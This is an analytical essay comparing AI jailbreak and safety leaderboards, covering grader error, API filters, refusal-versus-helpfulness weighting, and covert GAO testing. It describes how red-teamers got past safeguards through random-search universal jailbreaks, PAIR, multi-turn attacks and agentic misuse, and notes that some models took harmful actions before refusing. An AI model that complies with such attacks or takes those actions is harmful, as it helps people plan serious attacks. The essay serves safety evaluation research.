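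*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, goes further than the full study. It says $58 was enough for an attack on Grok that worked in every area. But a jailbreak had to be universal in only one area to count, and none was universal against Grok 4.5 in biology. The announcement also gives $24 as Grok's price in cybersecurity, its cheapest area, apparently by dividing the money spent by the number of jailbreaks found. Under the formula above, cybersecurity costs $206 and is the most expensive of the four areas in which Grok was jailbroken.

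The announcement's figure of more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower bound on the cost of breaking them, not an estimate. Grok 4.5 has the same bound in biology. By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 random attacks works, we can be 95% confident that no more than about three in 1,000 such attacks would, so an attacker should expect to need at least 333 attempts. Testing more attacks without a success would raise the bound. The "hundredfold" gap between the models therefore compares an estimated price with the limit of what the test could detect.

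The grader also makes the 75% threshold stricter than it looks. It is based on GPT-5.4-mini and missed 23.6% of the successes that people had identified. At that error rate, a jailbreak would need to succeed on about 98% of requests to reach a graded rate of 75% (0.75 / 0.764 ≈ 0.98). In biology, where the grader missed a third, even a jailbreak that worked on every request would average a graded rate of only 67%. Some jailbreaks do pass, including ten of the expert's against the older Grok 4.3, perhaps because their answers were easier to recognise. But the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology may partly be due to the grader's misses.

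FAR.AI argues that these errors don't affect comparisons, because the error rates were similar across models. The rates were similar for Gemini and Grok, where the grader missed 24.7% and 23.0% of successes. The check also included 200 responses from older Claude and GPT models, but the final review found no true successes among them, so the check can't measure the grader's miss rate on those models.

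### Credit for answering harmless requests

A model that refuses everything would top a scoreboard that counts only refusals of harmful requests. For this reason, the Safety Index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced on 1 December also tests models on harmless requests about the same subjects. The index combines four public tests with one of the company's own, which applies common attack techniques. The score averages the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless ones that it answers, with more weight on the refusals.

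The choice of weight can decide which model looks better. Consider the three imaginary chatbots from the discussion of signal detection, and suppose that refusals have either half or two thirds of the weight:

| Chatbot | Harmful refused | Harmless answered | Score with half | Score with two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 84% | 84 | 84 |
| With a stricter system prompt | 93% | 69% | 81 | 85 |
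| After better training | 93% | 93% | 93 | 93 |

The stricter prompt only makes the chatbot refuse more requests of every kind, but it lowers the score under one weighting and raises it under the other. Choosing the weight means judging how bad an unnecessary refusal is, and no jailbreak test can measure that.

Artificial Analysis launched the index alongside a list of risks that it developed with NVIDIA and Microsoft, with support from Gray Swan, Cisco, Scale and others. These partners helped identify the most concerning harms, and some sell models or security products. The index starts with harms that nearly everyone condemns and leaves out subjects such as bias, which avoids some disputes.

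Scale, which red-teams models for AI developers, companies and governments, tested six models on cyber misuse in September 2026. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes the test, which used 1,849 single-message prompts written by people using 20 tactics. A language model graded a response as a violation if it was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The most permissive model, an open one, produced violations on 44% of the prompts. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the two best stayed below 1%. With 1,849 prompts, the sampling error on the 44% is only about 2 percentage points either way, so the choice of prompts and the grading matter more.

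Oathout and colleagues recommend a more demanding test than the one behind these figures. They advise testing models as coding agents, judging whole conversations, and having cyber experts assess what the agent built. They also propose scoring separately how harmful the request was and how much closer the response brought the user to causing harm. When a model writes a working scanner, the finding is of medium severity if the user wants to check their own code and critical if the user has named a target. Attack success rates, including the 44%, do not reflect these differences.

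### Whether the score belongs to the model or its filter

Companies often screen requests before the model sees them. The *AI Security Leaderboard* study also sent its requests without any attack and recorded how many the company's API blocked. Its table averages the results from the two sets of requests and also lists the estimated price of a universal jailbreak wherever random search found one.

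| Area | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Grok 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100% | 90% | 99% | 82% |
| Cybersecurity | 100% | 88% | 0%, $581 | 0%, $206 |
| Chemistry | 100% | 1% | 1%, $307 | 39%, $102 |
| Radiological and nuclear | 100% | 11% | 0%, $393 | 6%, $136 |
| Explosives | 100% | 8% | 0%, $316 | 0%, $164 |

None of these plain requests reached Claude Fable 5, so the results don't show how it would have responded. Biology was the only area in which random search found no universal jailbreak for Gemini or Grok, and also the area in which their filters blocked the most requests. The filters probably contributed to that result, but they can't explain everything. The search also failed against GPT-5.6 Sol in chemistry, where its API blocked only 1% of plain requests. Grok's filter blocked 39% there, yet chemistry was the area in which Grok took the least effort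 to break.

Ubicloud, a cloud provider with its own safety scores, leaves blocked prompts out of the calculation and reports them separately. Suppose a filter blocks 90 of 100 harmful requests and the model complies with five of the other ten. FAR.AI's approach gives a success rate of 5%, and Ubicloud's gives 50%. The 5% rate describes the product customers use, while the 50% rate is closer to describing the model, but only on the ten requests the filter missed, which may be unusual. Ubicloud's method would have no responses to score for Claude Fable 5 on FAR.AI's plain requests.

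Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' services, but runs open models locally without safety classifiers. This comparison is fair for predicting where an attacker could get help, because someone who downloads a model can leave out the classifiers, but it is a poor measure of how well the developers trained their models. An open model can be quite usable without its protections, and FAR.AI's researchers wrote many of their test requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

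Open models don't always do worse, however. In *aiXamine* (2026), two open Qwen3.5 models scored above 99 out of 100 for resisting three kinds of jailbreak, slightly ahead of Claude 4.5 at 98.5.

### How far the boards agree

The security company F5 publishes another board, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a monthly index of resistance to common attacks. The boards rarely test the same model versions at the same time. Where figures allow a comparison, the table lists one model each from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

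| Results | Order, safest first |
|---|---|
| *aiXamine* | Claude 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard*, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol (tied), Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 |
| F5, an earlier month | Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| F5 Labs, a later month | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.7 High, GPT-5.4 |
| Gray Swan, November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon |

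A Claude model ranks first or ties for first in every list that includes one, and OpenAI's models rank above Google's wherever both appear. The positions of Grok and Gemini vary between boards. Versions, safeguards and test dates all differ, so these rankings are weak evidence about any single model. The best comparison is between Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3, which FAR.AI and F5 both tested, and each found a very large difference. FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks only for Grok, and F5 scored Claude at 91.62 and Grok at 26.99.

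Scores for the same model also change from month to month. Grok 4.3 scored 26.99 in one edition of F5's index and 16.25 in the July edition (F5 Labs, 2026). Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08 in July and 98.00 in a later edition. The attacks, the developer's safeguards or the model itself could have changed between editions. xAI's newer Grok 4.7 High placed third in the later edition with 93.31, so a company's earlier ranking is a poor guide to how its next model will score.

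One attack can determine most of a ranking. Claude 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-5 all scored between 98.8 and 99.5 on the fixed prompts that *aiXamine* labels "Jailbroken", but they scored 96, 38 and 75 respectively under the adaptive attack PAIR.

FAR.AI and F5 also disagree about the effect of reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer. The *AI Security Leaderboard* study ran most models at high reasoning levels because its researchers believe that more reasoning generally makes jailbreaks harder. F5 found that when a company offers versions with and without reasoning, the reasoning version reliably scores worse. Both could be right about different models or different attacks, but a board that tests only one reasoning level can't show how much that level affects the results.

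Findings from Cisco and FAR.AI in July 2026 could both be true of the same model, although they seemed to conflict even more directly. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reported success rates of up to 88% within five turns of conversation. Two days later, FAR.AI announced that two leading models had withstood its jailbreak test. A single success shows that a model isn't fully resistant, whereas FAR.AI's test counts a jailbreak only if it succeeds on three quarters of the requests.

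Tests without attacks can be especially misleading. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, tested 15 open models as agents on 735 harmful requests from real conversations. The Chinese news report *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (凤凰网科技, 2026) says that other models graded the results and that Kimi K3.1 Pro was the second safest, complying in 8.4% of runs. But *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, cited earlier, found compliance rates of up to 99.4% for the same model under one fixed technique, though on different harms.

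Arena's repeated runs also fit the earlier evidence that success is concentrated on certain requests. The most permissive model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, complied in 44.2% of runs, and it complied with 68.3% of requests at least once in five runs. If every request had the same chance of success, it would have complied at least once with about 95% of them. 凤凰网科技 reports that models that immediately used a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that first replied in words. Some models refused only after they had taken an action, so a grader that read only the final answer could have missed the action.

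Scoreboards disagree partly because the people who design the tests make different choices. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners who build or use red-teaming datasets. The practitioners' professional backgrounds affected whether they saw red teaming as open-ended exploration or as sorting responses into categories. Some wrote new datasets, while others reused existing ones or drew on people's conversations with models. The researchers conclude that practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook who uses the model, in what context and how they interact with it. Interviews can't show how much these choices change a score, but they help explain why two competent teams can produce different tests under the same name.

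### How developers compare models

Developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms and compare each model with the one before it, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. If the test stays the same, the comparison can support a claim that the new model is better. It can't show that the new model is safe enough to release, because the old model may have been very weak.

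The comparison can also favour the new model if the developer builds the test from earlier models' mistakes, as OpenAI did with its "challenging prompts". Suppose two models each fail on any prompt 10% of the time, at random. A tester sends 1,000 prompts to the old model and keeps the 100 or so it fails on. The new model will fail on about ten of those, which looks like a tenfold improvement. The old model would also fail on about ten if the tester ran it again, so developers should rerun the old model on the same prompts before comparing the two.

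Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) recommends that organisations publish a success rate for each family of attacks whenever they release a model, which would let readers weight the families themselves. Cisco, which sells AI security products, also suggests a manual review if a model's rates under two testing regimes differ by more than 15 percentage points. In a small test, chance alone can produce a gap that large. With 50 independent requests in each regime and a true rate of 50% in both, it would do so about 13% of the time.

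Developers also bring in outside experts before release. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute describes work with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on its filters. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, which he defines as reusable recipes for getting harmful and accurate information over many interactions. For both companies, the team found attacks, reported them and helped fix them.

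A success rate is an awkward summary of red-teaming in which experts find attacks and the company fixes them. A rate measured before a fix describes a system that the company is about to change, and after the fix the known attack may no longer work. The time experts need to find the next attack is a more informative measure of the repaired system. But that time depends on their skill and on what they learned in earlier rounds, and once someone publishes a working attack, the next person may need only minutes. Reports that measure effort in hours or dollars still need to specify the attacker.

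### Scores and events after release

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) tested products that people actually use, posing as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four produced feasible information for planning a physical attack, each in less than 12 hours. Every platform's safeguards reacted at some point, for instance by refusing a request or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. They then checked the information through research, surveillance and interviews with experts.

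This shows that a model with "no universal jailbreak" can still fail seriously. It doesn't contradict FAR.AI's results for Claude and GPT, which came from later models and a much stricter definition of success. GAO's time limit can't be used to rank the four products, since all of them failed within it, and GAO cautions that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

Known cases of misuse are hard to compare with the public scoreboards. Oathout and colleagues recount that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, with the AI doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the work. Anthropic's models lead most of the rankings above, but the attack doesn't prove those rankings wrong. It came before these tests and used a coding agent, which many jailbreak tests don't cover. Attackers may also prefer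 the most capable model to the one that is easiest to break, and a company that monitors its users closely will discover more misuse than one that doesn't.

The *AI Security Leaderboard* study cites cases of lone attackers, a terrorist group and states using AI, but it doesn't examine whether the models that were easier to break were misused more often. Testing that would require the number of hostile users of each product, the share who got useful help, and the same standard of detection at every company. The OpenAI research by Williams and colleagues, described in the previous section, comes closest to such a test, but it mostly covered ordinary users, not attackers. There is therefore little evidence here that a model's scoreboard position predicts how much people will misuse the model.

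Even an accurate ranking of products might not predict total harm. FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others, so overall security depends on the weakest capable model the attacker can access. If that is right, better safeguards on one product will reduce misuse of that product but may mostly send attackers to other models. Total harm would fall only if some attackers gave up, got caught while searching, or had to settle for a less capable model.
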